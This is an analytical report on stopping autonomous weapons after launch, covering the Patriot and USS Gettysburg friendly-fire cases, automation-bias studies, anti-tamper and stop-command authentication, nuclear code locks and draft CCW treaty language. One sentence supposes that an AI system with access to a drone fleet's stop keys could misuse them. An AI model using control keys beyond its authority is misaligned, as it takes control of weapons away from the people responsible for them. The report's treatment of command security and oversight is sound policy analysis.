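According to Central Command's summary of the inquiry, reported in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), two Patriot batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile. Each report made the operators more confident. They treated the reports as independent confirmation, but all the sensors involved belonged to the Patriot system.

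Hawley gives a different account of the launch. Electromagnetic interference had created a false missile track on the radar, and the tactical director at the command centre ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to "ready." The director wanted only to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. While searching for the nonexistent ballistic missile, the interceptor found the F/A-18. The director either did not know that "ready" now meant "fire" or forgot under pressure.

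The two accounts may be compatible. According to the summary quoted in NBC News Clone's *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, the centre ordered a battery "to launch status" and violated the procedures for doing so. That would fit Hawley's description of a misunderstood order. The article is a rewritten version of a news report, so it is a weak source.

Patriot operators could still have aborted the interceptors in flight. An Army board decided that the evidence available at the time justified an abort and recommended a reprimand for the tactical director, but Central Command said it would not discipline anyone. Hawley calls the board's judgment hindsight bias and doubts that the launch crew ever knew for certain that they had engaged an F/A-18. According to White's father, in the same rewritten report, the missiles hit less than 10 seconds after the pilot saw them launch. If so, someone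 had to notice the error, decide to abort and send the command in less time than the operator in the example needs to save the bus.

Patriot's settings were also poorly suited to the war. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, compared nine engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles with some 41,000 coalition sorties. If the software had mistaken one sortie in 4,500 for a missile, the crews would have faced as many false alarms as real attacks. The board described the operating protocol as largely automatic and called for more operator oversight and control. Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024) traces the shootdowns of coalition aircraft further back, to flaws in how the military buys systems and develops software.

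However, tighter human control limited Patriot's ability to defend against missiles. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and none caused damage or deaths. After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force stopped Patriot units from firing without specific approval, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often arrives before a unit can get approval, so the rule in effect took Patriot out of the war. No more Iraqi missiles came. The two shootdowns made up 18% of Patriot's engagements, a rate the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable.

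### A ceasefire order that took almost five minutes

On 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that was about to land on an aircraft carrier in the Red Sea. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the ship had misidentified the jet as a cruise missile fired by the Houthis, a Yemeni armed group. Both aviators ejected and survived. The ship then fired at a second F/A-18, and the missile passed one or two plane lengths behind it.

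In this case, people did call for a cease-fire, but their calls went unheard or were ignored. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that somebody said "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit. The Navy's investigators found that the battle watch captain gave no order to break engage, hold fire or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement.

Five minutes is 15 times the 20 seconds allotted. The aircrew knew most about the mistake, and their warning had to reach people in the control room who were confused about what they were shooting at. The ship's IFF equipment was faulty, and the sailors on watch did not know it. The investigators held the commanding officer responsible because he could have understood and dealt with these problems beforehand.

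U.S. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) reports that Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three American F-15Es in March 2026 and that all six crew members survived. Central Command did not yet know the cause, so the incident cannot be counted as a failure to supervise an automated weapon.

### Automation bias in experiments

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its accuracy justifies. A person can make an error of commission by following bad advice, or an error of omission by failing to act because the system raised no alarm.

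Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from features such as its tail shape. They then usually received a recommendation, described as coming from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the recommendation was right.

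People who knew a little about AI deferred to it most. The estimated chance of switching after AI advice was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those in the middle, and 16% for those with the most. The AI was often right, so some of these switches were sensible, and the figures measure reliance on the AI rather than error.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the AI's advice against a visual guide, the cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of trials and the survey group in 9.0%.

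Those percentages understate the problem because they include trials in which the AI was right. When Kahn and colleagues analyzed only the trials with wrong advice, and adjusted for differences such as skill in the practice rounds, they estimated that cadets accepted the advice 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%. The cadets made these errors even though they could have checked the advice themselves.

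Both groups also failed to follow correct advice in about 45% of trials. This error could matter as much for stopping a weapon, because an operator might dismiss a correct warning. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the result. But participants in the experiment who kept their answer may simply have been confident in it, so the 45% may not reflect distrust alone.

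The experiment did not test errors of omission, which may be the bigger danger for someone supervising an autonomous weapon, because the operator has to notice a bad attack when the software reports nothing unusual. The cadets also worked for a median of 12 minutes and were not under fire. They had to make a decision in each trial, whereas a Patriot crew may wait all day to make one. An Army general described the job to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic."

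### Whether training and design can help

The difference between cadets and the public suggests that training may reduce automation bias. Kahn and colleagues note that they cannot prove this, because the cadets volunteered for the study, West Point selects its students, and the public took the survey in 2022, three years before the cadets.

Cadets also changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when the researchers described the adviser, whether AI or human, as extensively tested, and in 4.6% when they described it as still in testing. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. In real life it often would be, but in this experiment the description had no bearing on whether the advice was right. A cadet who defers to a reassuring label might also have trusted the Patriot system in 2003, as its crews had learned to do.

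After the shootdowns, the Army added oversight to Patriot's chain of command and taught crews to question the system's classifications. Hawley credits the Army with these changes but found that it had not substantially lengthened the training, and that similar mistakes still occurred in operational tests, especially when events did not follow the script. In 2013 the Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, also judged Patriot training inadequate for complex engagements.

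More hours of the same drills might not be enough. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* explains that one team studying Patriot asked for "expertise" and not just "training" because it wanted crews who could think critically about an unfamiliar situation. That takes job experience, mentoring and time. Hawley adds that Army personnel practices reassign operators before they become truly proficient.

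Better interface design can prevent some errors that operators would otherwise have to be trained to catch. If the tactical director's screen had shown that a launcher would fire automatically as soon as it became ready, the order near Karbala might have been different. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, finds that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained users such as pilots, and recommends keeping designs consistent across upgrades. Kahn and colleagues cite evidence that the most effective designs make people check the output for themselves, and that explanations that are simplistic or demanding can increase misplaced trust.

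But if an interface made the operator in the example spend 10 more seconds verifying each target, the stop command would take effect one second after impact. The extra check would work better before the dive begins, while the munition is still circling and the operator can wait.

A more accurate weapon may be harder to supervise. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. An operator who has watched 999 correct attacks has had little practice at spotting a wrong one. Hawley came to doubt that any amount of training could fully solve this problem, and thinks it is unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably.

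## Anti-tamper protection and control of the stop command

A munition that accepts stop commands has to distinguish its operators from anyone else who might send one, and it has to resist tampering by people who get hold of it. The Department of Defense addresses both problems in one clause of Directive 3000.09, which calls for system safety, anti-tamper mechanisms and cybersecurity "appropriate" to the "potential consequences of an unintended engagement or unauthorized parties interfering" with the weapon.

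Under the clause, a drone that only jams radios needs less protection than one with a large warhead. The clause also covers semi-autonomous weapons. The directive neither defines anti-tamper mechanisms nor ranks the consequences, so each programme has to judge how much protection is enough.

The directive lists enemy "infiltration into the industrial supply chain" among the causes of failure, so tampering may start in a factory. For weapons that need senior approval, officials review anti-tamper mechanisms both before development and before fielding. They also check that someone will monitor the weapon's use, data and surroundings for changes that could make it fail.

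An intruder might turn a weapon on civilians or friendly troops instead of stealing or disabling it. Gallego (2026), a US senator, raised this risk in a letter to Hegseth a week after the White House ordered the directive's revision. He fears that adversaries could manipulate hastily fielded weapons into such killings, and that allies would then restrict American access to their bases and airspace. He cites no case of this and asks whether the Pentagon has studied the possibility.

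### Protecting secrets and protecting control

The Department of Defense's *Anti-Tamper (AT)* (2015) sets the general policy, which mainly protects "critical program information," roughly the technology that gives an American weapon its advantage, from people who would copy it or develop countermeasures. The policy also covers exports, because selling a weapon abroad gives more people a chance to take it apart.

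This policy and Directive 3000.09 can lead to different requirements for the same weapon. The Defense Acquisition University's *Critical Program Information Risk Assessment* explains that critical program information normally consists of capabilities unique to the department, and that some programmes have none. A drone built from commercial motors, a commercial camera and widely available software might have no secrets worth protecting, so the general policy would give its designers no reason to add anti-tamper protection. Directive 3000.09 would, because an intruder might turn the drone on its owners. Conversely, a missile's stealth coating would need protection under the general policy but not under Directive 3000.09, because scraping off a sample does not change what the missile hits.

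Anti-tamper protection and control of the stop command also differ in what counts as success. A circuit that wipes everything has kept the secrets safe, even if the weapon is ruined. But if a munition in flight wrongly detects tampering and erases the key it uses to check commands, the operator can no longer call off the attack, even though the secrets are still safe.

Anti-tamper protection partly overlaps with control of the stop command, because the general anti-tamper policy's definition includes preventing the "alteration of a system due to reverse engineering." The Department of Defense's *DoDI 5000.83* (2020), which Directive 3000.09 cites, covers reverse engineering as well as cyber and supply-chain risks. Directive 3000.09 does not cite the general anti-tamper policy, but that policy still applies to any autonomous weapon that contains critical program information.

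Deciding how much protection is enough has been hard even when the only aim was secrecy. In 2008 GAO found that Pentagon programme managers struggled to identify critical technologies, threats and sufficient protection, and that the department lacked department-wide direction for its anti-tamper policy. The policy then rested on two memorandums, from 1999 and 2001, which the 2015 directive replaced.

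### What the protection does

Tamper detection starts with a sensor that registers when somebody opens the casing or cuts a wire. The sensor has to work while the weapon sits in a depot with its main power off, so it usually needs its own small battery, another part that ages.

A weapon that detects tampering often erases the key to its guidance software, which it stores in encrypted form. The key is kept in a separate small memory. Erasing it takes a fraction of a second, far less than overwriting all the software, and makes the software unreadable.

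To authenticate a command, the sender's equipment uses a secret key to calculate a short code from it and attaches the code to the message. The munition repeats the calculation with the same key and obeys only if the codes match. A serial number in each command lets the munition reject a recording of an old one. Some designs use digital signatures instead. The munition then holds only a public key, which can check commands but cannot create them, so a captured munition contains nothing that would let the enemy command the others.

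The last common measure is a check that nobody has altered the software. Before the munition starts, a small trusted program calculates a fingerprint of the main software and compares it with the fingerprint of the version its makers approved. If the two differ, the munition does not start. The check establishes only that the software is the approved version, so software that mistakes a milk tanker for a missile launcher would still pass if its makers had approved it.

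### The code locks on nuclear weapons

US nuclear weapons have had such protection for decades. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered code locks for the American nuclear weapons in Europe, some of which allied forces would have used in a war. These locks are called permissive action links. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996), a chapter of a safety manual, describes them together with two related features:

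- A permissive action link requires a code before the circuits that prepare the warhead for arming will work.
- Command disablement lets somebody disable critical parts of the warhead.
- An active protection system may detect tampering and disable critical parts without waiting for a person.

The locks also limit guessing. Nuclear Weapon Archive, a reference site, lists several generations, from four-digit switches to six-digit ones that lock after a limited number of wrong tries. If a lock allowed ten tries, a thief entering random codes would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of guessing a four-digit code and a 1 in 100,000 chance of guessing a six-digit one.

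Besides using codes, the United States keeps its few thousand nuclear weapons under guard and lets few people near them. The Department of Energy's *Security and Use Control of Nuclear Explosives and Nuclear Weapons* (2026), an order issued in August, requires a reliability programme for certain staff, inspections to confirm that nobody has altered the locks, and measures against malicious components from suppliers. It also requires preparations to recover a lost or stolen weapon. An earlier version, from 2015, refers to a separate technical manual on handling the codes.

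These locks work only before launch, and no code can recall a nuclear missile in flight. War on the Rocks describes them as a first barrier, intended to keep warheads safe in transit and storage. A warhead stays inert if its owner loses the code, but a drone usually keeps going if it never receives its stop command, so losing contact makes the drone more dangerous.

### Applying this to cheap drones

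A code entered at the launcher is the nuclear weapons safeguard that would transfer best to drones. The crew is beside the drone and has time to enter the code, and an enemy who captured a crate of locked drones could not simply use them. The code would have no effect on a drone already in the air.

The rest of the protection depends on weapons being few and closely guarded, and the Pentagon is moving away from both conditions. When Hegseth announced the new Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September, he said the military needs "both quality and quantity," according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. A cheap FPV drone costs roughly $350, judging by the cable prices in Ukraine. If a tamper-resistant chip cost $50, it would add about 14% to the price. An army could afford that, but not a guard and a vetted custodian for each drone.

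An army that uses drones in large numbers will lose many of them. If it launches 10,000 and 2% come down intact on enemy ground, the enemy has 200 to study. The army will not mount 200 recovery missions, so the designer has to assume that the enemy has several working drones and months to examine them.

If every drone uses the same secret key to verify the stop command, anyone who extracts the key from one drone compromises the whole fleet. Giving each drone its own key limits the damage to that drone, but stopping a fleet of 10,000 then requires 10,000 separate messages, which would take about 17 minutes at ten per second. A digital signature avoids both problems because headquarters can sign one message that every drone can check. But anyone who obtains the signing key and can send messages to the drones can stop them all.

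Lockout, which disables a nuclear weapon after repeated wrong codes, is poorly suited to drones. A person has to get past guards to enter codes into a nuclear weapon, but anyone within range can transmit to a drone. If a drone shut itself down after a few bad commands, an enemy could disable it by sending them.

No army appears to have published how it manages keys for a large drone fleet, so it is hard to tell how well these arrangements work in practice.

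### A stop command can disarm its owner

The Department of Energy's rules for nuclear weapons require protection against both "deliberate unauthorized use" and "denial of authorized use." The second means preventing the weapon from working when the proper authority orders its use. The rules also require staff to assess whether a control that improves one aspect of safety or security harms another, and to document the trade-off.

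A remote stop on a drone reduces the harm from mistaken attacks but creates a new way to block authorized use. Suppose an army launches 1,000 munitions in a week and ten of them dive at the wrong target. At the success rates in the earlier illustration, with one operator watching each munition, stop commands would prevent six of the ten mistakes if the link is clear and about two if it is jammed. Suppose also there is a 1% chance that the enemy obtains the fleet's stop key that week and disables all 1,000 munitions. The expected loss is ten munitions, which seems small compared with the benefit of preventing even two mistaken strikes.

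But the average is misleading, because the army would lose nothing in 99 weeks out of 100 and its entire drone force in the other, and an enemy with the key would probably wait to use it until the week of an offensive. A commander could reasonably reject a remote stop because of that risk. Without one, though, nobody can correct a mistake after launch, and the onboard limits are the only safeguard left.

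An insider could also misuse the command. This could be a disloyal officer or, in principle, an AI system with access to the keys. Authentication does not prevent such misuse, because the command is genuine.

Designers can keep the stop command and limit the harm its misuse can do. They can make each key work only for one unit's drones, and only for a day. They can also have the drone fly home instead of destroying itself, so that the army loses only a sortie to a false command. These measures don't remove the conflict. A War on the Rocks article about limited nuclear strikes argues that no command system can reconcile the flexibility that war requires with tight control over the weapons. A mistake with a drone has far smaller consequences, which is a reason to accept looser control, but there are many more drones and so more chances for a mistake.

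### Who should hold the keys

The operating unit can send the stop command fastest because its operator is watching the video, and there may be only seconds to stop a dive. But the unit is also the most likely to be overrun and have its equipment captured, and it may not know that a ceasefire has just begun.

A higher headquarters can protect its keys better and is more likely to hear about a ceasefire. But it is slower to act, and distance from the fighting does not guarantee a clear view of it. On the Gettysburg, the battle watch captain took almost five minutes to order a halt to the ship's own missiles.

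NATO allies have long shared control of nuclear weapons. Under the arrangement that the Department of Defense described in 1996, an American custodial unit handed a weapon to an allied unit only after valid orders had come through both the NATO and the American chains of command. A country that exported drones could keep similar control by retaining a stop key, but the buyer would then depend on the exporter's goodwill during a war. SpaceX's decision to cut off Russian Starlink users shows how quickly an outside party can change what a force can do.

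The manufacturer may have the most power over the weapons, even without a stop key. If it alone can sign software updates that the weapons will accept, it can change anything they do. The White House memorandum of June 2026 tries to prevent this by prohibiting companies and adversaries from being able to disable or degrade AI systems that US forces depend on, or materially modify them "without Federal Government knowledge and approval." It is unclear from the wording whether approval can excuse disabling a system or only modifying it.

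The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) attaches the condition of prior approval to all three and applies the ban to any entity, "commercial or otherwise." On that reading, a manufacturer or an ally could keep a stop key only with the government's permission.

The memorandum directs agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, and limits any exception to a year. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* treats the rule against vendors disabling systems as the government's central demand. The policy protects the government from its suppliers but does not settle who inside the military should control the stop command.

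Several holders can share control. Suppose three officers each hold a key, each has a 90% chance of being reachable in time, and the enemy has a 1% chance of obtaining any particular key. If these chances are independent:

| Keys needed to stop the fleet | Chance of sending a genuine stop in time | Chance that the enemy can send a false one |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of three | 99.9% | 3% |
| Any two of three | 97.2% | 0.03% |
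| All three | 72.9% | 0.0001% |

Requiring two of the three keys instead of one cuts the risk of a false stop about a hundredfold and reduces availability by less than three percentage points. The risk falls by less if all three keys are on the same network, because a single break-in could expose all of them.

An operator with only nine seconds to stop a munition cannot wait for a second officer's approval. One person should probably be able to stop a single munition, while stopping the whole fleet should require two. An enemy who stole an operator's key could then disable only the munitions under that operator's control.

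### When protection outlives the weapon

Anti-tamper protection can make a weapon harder to make safe, which is why Article 3 of *Protocol II as Amended on 3 May 1996* bans the use of self-deactivating mines with anti-handling devices designed to keep working after the mine has deactivated. If the main fuze and the anti-handling device depend on the same battery, both stop working when it runs out. A spring-loaded switch under the mine needs no battery, so it could still set off the mine years later.

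The rule covers only self-deactivating mines whose anti-handling device is designed to outlast the mine, so a device that does so because of a fault does not appear to break it. A hand-laid anti-vehicle mine does not have to deactivate itself, and if it doesn't, the rule lets it keep a working anti-handling device for as long as the mine lasts. Another paragraph of Article 3 protects deminers while they are still searching for mines, by banning any mine specifically designed to explode when an ordinary mine detector passes over it.

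An anti-handling device cannot distinguish an enemy soldier from a deminer. A drone's tamper sensor has the same weakness, because an enemy technician and a bomb-disposal team from the drone's own side both have to open the casing. Detonating the warhead in response would protect the drone's secrets but kill whoever opened it. Erasing the cryptographic keys is much safer, but the drone may then be unable to authenticate a genuine command to make itself safe. The circuit that erases the keys must therefore also disconnect the warhead from its detonator.

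## Applying the mine rule to autonomous weapons

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the parent treaty of the mine protocol, has no protocol on autonomous weapons. From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts (the GGE on LAWS) drafted elements for a possible agreement, and one clause would apply the mine protocol's mechanisms to these weapons. The group's *Rolling text* (2025), in its version of 18 December 2025, asks states to ensure that lethal autonomous weapons "can be deactivated in a timely manner and/or incorporate" at least one of three automatic mechanisms: self-destruction, self-neutralization or self-deactivation (section III, paragraph 7(D)). The group had accepted this wording only provisionally, on the understanding that nothing was agreed until everything was agreed.

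### "Should", "timely" and "and/or"

Paragraph 7 lists measures that states "should" take, as examples of how to keep weapons under human judgement and control. A state could therefore leave out a stop mechanism and argue that its other precautions gave people enough control. But under paragraph 8, states "must" take the measures into account when designing, developing and using the weapons, so a state would at least have to consider a stop mechanism.

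Delegations argued hard over whether to use "shall" or "should". The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a machine-made transcript, records that in September the chair dropped a paragraph because some states would not accept "shall", while "should" might have weakened their existing duties. The stop clause did not risk weakening an existing duty, since the general law of war contains no specific duty to fit autonomous weapons with a stop mechanism.

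The draft sets no time limit for "timely" deactivation and does not indicate when the time starts. In the earlier example of a munition diving at a bus, a stop was timely only if it took effect within 20 seconds. After a ceasefire, an hour might be soon enough for a munition that was still circling. "Timely" also applies only to deactivation, so the draft, read literally, would allow a self-destruct timer set for a year.

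The wording "and/or" lets states comply by providing a way to deactivate the weapon, an automatic mechanism, or both. A weapon that nobody can contact after launch complies if it has a timer, and one that accepts commands needs no automatic backup, even though an enemy could jam those commands. The mine protocol is stricter with scattered anti-personnel mines, which must have a second mechanism in case the first fails.

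Some flexibility is justified, because a torpedo deep under water cannot receive a radio command and a sentry gun outside a barracks should not blow itself up. But the draft does not define the automatic mechanisms. Unless the mine protocol's definition of self-deactivation applies, a manufacturer could claim that any electric drone deactivates itself when its flight battery runs out, even if its warhead is still live.

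Other measures in the list would support the stop mechanism. Paragraph 7(B) calls for limits on duration, area and the number of attacks, which the mechanism could enforce. Paragraph 7(C) would prevent the system from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention, which matters because a timer would be of little use if the weapon could extend its own deadline.

The vocabulary comes from mine law, and the United States was an early advocate of applying it to autonomous weapons. In a 2018 working paper for the expert group, it presented self-destruct, self-deactivation and self-neutralization mechanisms as a way for autonomous functions to reduce harm to civilians. In its 2023 report, the group called for limits on targets, duration and scope, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report*. The stop clause seems to have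 been added to those limits only in the later drafts.

### The final report of September 2026

The clause was still in the draft when the experts began their last week of talks. In a statement on 1 September, Human Rights Watch urged states to keep paragraph 36, whose components included the ability to "deactivate or neutralize" the weapon (*Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, 2026).

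On the final day, American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the text, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*, which relays a Washington Post investigation. They had the group remove a requirement that people review targets identified by AI, and language calling for "predictable" and "reliable" weapons. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) adds that the group cut the references to design and development, explainability and traceability.

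Neither account lists the stop clause among the cuts. In a machine-made United Nations transcript from that day, Türkiye comments on another measure in paragraph 36, so the list still existed a few hours before the experts adopted the report. The following week, the chair told a preparatory meeting that the report included measures for exercising human control, according to the United Nations transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The clause therefore probably survived in some form, but these sources do not prove it or give its final wording. UNODA lists the final report as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. Its official date is 4 September, although the talks ran into the early hours of the 5th.

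The known cuts would weaken the clause even if the group kept its wording. A self-destruct mechanism has to be part of a weapon's design, so a text that no longer mentions design and development is a poor basis for requiring one. If the text also omits reliability, a mechanism that works only half the time might satisfy the clause.

The clause may also cover fewer weapons than it appears to. The chair recorded an understanding that a "specific group of targets" means one that the people planning or carrying out the attack have picked themselves, such as a particular formation. A weapon limited to such a group seems to fall outside the definition, so a drone sent after one tank formation would not need a stop mechanism under this text, even if nobody could recall it.

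### Two more years of talks

The report was not binding, and the CCW's parties had to decide what to do with it at their Seventh Review Conference in November 2026. Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed negotiating a binding treaty. Khaama Press's *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters, reports that around 100 countries supported binding rules and that the United States, Russia and Israel were among the opponents.

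Any one of the 128 parties can block a decision, and the conference agreed to something short of treaty negotiations. Anews reports that the experts now have two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, which relays The Guardian's reporting, says they must do so by consensus. It also says that Russia led the opposition and obstructed the talks, while American delegates were reluctant to accept a binding treaty but looked for a compromise.

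Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said that a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. The stop clause therefore binds nobody and may never do so. The need for consensus could still favour it over more ambitious proposals, because the major military powers would give up little by accepting it.

Procedural disputes also prevented the conference from reviewing how states implement the existing convention. That is a bad sign for any new rule that depends on states reporting on themselves, as the mine protocol does.

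### Where the comparison with mines holds

A mine stays where it landed, so when its timer runs out, it explodes in a place that was already dangerous. But an autonomous drone could be anywhere along its route when it has to stop.

Suppose a munition flies 18 km to its search area at 30 m/s, and its route crosses a town 3 km wide. The flight takes ten minutes, including 100 seconds above the town. If the munition drops whenever it loses its link, and the link is equally likely to fail at any point, one failure in six will bring it down on the town. Its designers could have it wait until it has passed the town, but then it would stay active for up to 100 seconds after it should have stopped.

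A better design would immediately disconnect the warhead from its detonator and then fly the drone to open ground. A falling drone can still kill somebody, but it is much less dangerous without a working warhead. The drone can only reach open ground if it can still steer, which it may not be able to do if a fault caused the stop.

Many autonomous weapons are also reusable. No navy would accept a timer that sank an uncrewed ship after a patrol, and a rechargeable battery does not meet the mine protocol's definition of self-deactivation. But the warhead could meet it if the fuze ran only on a small single-use battery that started at launch. The warhead would stop working within hours, and the crew could fit a new battery if the drone returned.

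For a sentry gun, the nearest equivalent is permission to fire that expires. The gun might lock itself after 12 hours unless a soldier renewed that permission. Soldiers could start renewing it out of habit, so the rule would also need a limit on renewals, like the three-restart limit on the American MOPMS mine dispenser.

The mine rule best fits a drone that has crashed without exploding, because it lies still with a warhead that might kill whoever disturbs it. An electrically fired warhead could stop working when its single-use battery runs out, just as a mine does, although deminers would still have to treat the warhead as dangerous.

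### Why testing samples is not enough

A manufacturer can test a mine's timer by activating a few thousand mines and counting those still intact at the deadline. Shared defects complicate the result, but every mine gets the same signal to stop, the passage of time.

An autonomous weapon may have to stop because it has crossed a boundary, lost its target or received a command. Stopping in each case depends on software, and every copy of a weapon normally runs the same software. A flaw in that software would be in every copy, so testing 3,000 copies in the same conditions will give the same result each time.

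Suppose a weapon fails to stop whenever the enemy both jams the control link and falsifies the satellite signal, and the enemy does this on 2% of the occasions when the weapon should stop. On a test range without jamming, all 3,000 weapons tested might stop correctly. That would normally be strong evidence of a failure rate below one in 1,000, but the rate in combat would be at least 2%, or 20 times higher. The enemy could raise it further by learning which combination works and using it more often.

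The December draft calls for testing that includes "realistic simulations" of how the weapons would operate. Engineers can easily simulate thousands of combinations of faults, but only those that somebody has thought to include. A timer in the fuze with no connection to the targeting software avoids most of this problem. Engineers could test it much as they test a mine's timer, and a software update would not alter it.

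### What a numerical standard would have to specify

The mine protocol had to set only two failure rates and two deadlines. A comparable standard for an autonomous weapon would have to answer more questions. The answers below are hypothetical and apply to a drone that destroys itself when it attacks.

| Question | Possible answer |
|---|---|
| What triggers the stop? | The deadline, the boundary, a genuine command, or 6 seconds without a signal |
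| How quickly must it work? | The attack ends within 2 seconds, and the warhead is dead within 24 hours |
| What counts as stopping? | The drone attacks nothing else, and its fuze can no longer set off the warhead |
| Where may the drone come down? | On ground that the planner has marked as empty |
| How often may it fail? | The attack continues in at most 1 in 100 cases, and at most 1 in 1,000 warheads stay live |
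| In what conditions? | Jamming, false satellite signals, extreme cold and damage to the drone |
| When must testers repeat the tests? | After any change that could affect the stop |

The standard would also have to specify what the failures are a percentage of. Suppose an army launches 1,000 drones, 50 of them reach a point at which they should stop, and five carry on. The failure rate is 10% of the required stops but 0.5% of the drones launched, and a manufacturer would prefer to quote the second figure. Similarly, if the standard counted only the commands that a drone received, a drone with a very poor radio could pass.

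The 10% failure rate that the protocol allows for a mine's self-destruct mechanism would be too high for a drone in flight. If that mechanism fails, the mine's battery has another 90 days to run down before the second limit applies. But a drone that fails to break off a dive will hit something within seconds, too soon for a battery that disables the warhead a day later to help, so nearly all the reliability has to come from the first mechanism.

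Testing this would be affordable for cheap drones. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of stops fail, a tester needs 299 successes in a row. Repeating that in six different conditions takes 1,794 flights. At $350 a drone, the price of a cheap first-person-view model, the tests would cost about $630,000 even if every drone were lost. At $50,000 a drone, they would cost about $90 million. A major software update could require repeating all the tests.

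A treaty could reasonably set a maximum failure rate for the fuze timer alone, and require realistic tests of the software without setting a rate for it. Although this would leave the most important failures without a numerical limit, it would avoid a figure that looked precise but covered only test-range conditions.

### The dispute over technical fixes

Supporters of built-in safeguards argue that they reduce harm and that major powers will accept them. Mine law supports the second claim. China, India, Israel, Pakistan, Russia and the United States accepted the mine protocol, which requires such safeguards, but none joined the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997. Several of the strongest military powers also oppose binding rules on autonomous weapons, while US policy already requires these weapons to break off an attack if they cannot keep it within their commanders' intentions.

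Critics object that a safeguard can make a weapon seem acceptable. The negotiators of the Mine Ban Treaty faced this issue because the United States wanted to keep the self-destructing anti-personnel mines in its mixed anti-tank systems. They refused to make an exception, and the United States did not sign.

The fear of legitimizing mines was only part of the case against an exception. A mine with a four-hour timer cannot distinguish a child from a soldier during those four hours, and some timers fail. An exception would also have let countries with advanced industries keep their mines while poorer ones gave theirs up, which would have made it harder to persuade other countries to join.

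Much of the disagreement depends on when the harm happens. Mines often kill civilians years after the fighting has moved on, and a timer addresses that danger. The main fear with an autonomous weapon is that it will pick the wrong target during the attack, while it is working within all its limits. A timer would not have saved the milk tanker in the earlier example. The argument that automatic mechanisms reduce harm is therefore weaker for autonomous weapons than for mines, except where the mechanisms disable an unexploded warhead or limit how long a weapon can search.

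The political argument for these safeguards may be stronger for autonomous weapons than for mines. Many armies could give up anti-personnel mines without much loss, but the major powers expect autonomous weapons to be central to future wars. A ban that those powers did not join would not cover the armies most likely to use the weapons, although it might still put pressure on those powers by making the weapons less acceptable.

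States can also combine a ban with restrictions. Human Rights Watch asked them to keep the stop clause and to ban autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC wants to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and to restrict the rest. SIPRI notes that states still disagree about which types and uses to ban and which to restrict.

### The cluster munition exemption

The Convention on Cluster Munitions of 2008 shows how a treaty can combine a ban with required safeguards. It prohibits most weapons that scatter explosive submunitions. Apart from special types such as air-defence munitions, one of these weapons escapes the ban only if it meets five conditions:

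- It contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions.
- Each submunition weighs more than 4 kg.
- Each is designed to detect and engage a single target.
- Each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism.
- Each has an electronic self-deactivating feature.

Self-destruction alone is not enough. The Israeli M85 has a self-destruct mechanism but fails all five tests. This is because each shell in the Lebanon study carried 49 small bomblets that could not detect targets, and their backup was a burning fuze instead of an electronic one.

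The exemption covers shells such as the German SMArt 155 and the Franco-Swedish BONUS. Each shell releases two submunitions that scan the ground for vehicles as they fall, then fire a metal slug at one they detect. Nobody chooses which vehicle is hit, so these weapons arguably select their own targets. If so, a humanitarian disarmament treaty already permits a narrow class of autonomous weapons, provided that each munition contains only a few submunitions and each submunition aims at a single object and has both stop features.

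The convention limits the danger from the exempt weapons mainly by capping the number of submunitions in each, so even a high failure rate leaves few duds. It does not set a maximum failure rate for these weapons. If 10% of the submunitions failed, 100 shells carrying two each would leave 20 duds, while 100 shells carrying 49 each would leave 490.

A treaty on autonomous weapons could adopt the same structure. It might ban them unless they attacked only military equipment, made one attack per launch, stayed within a defined area, accepted a stop command wherever a link was possible, and carried a warhead that deactivated itself. The December draft lists similar measures, but only as examples of what states "should" do, whereas the cluster munition rule makes every condition compulsory.

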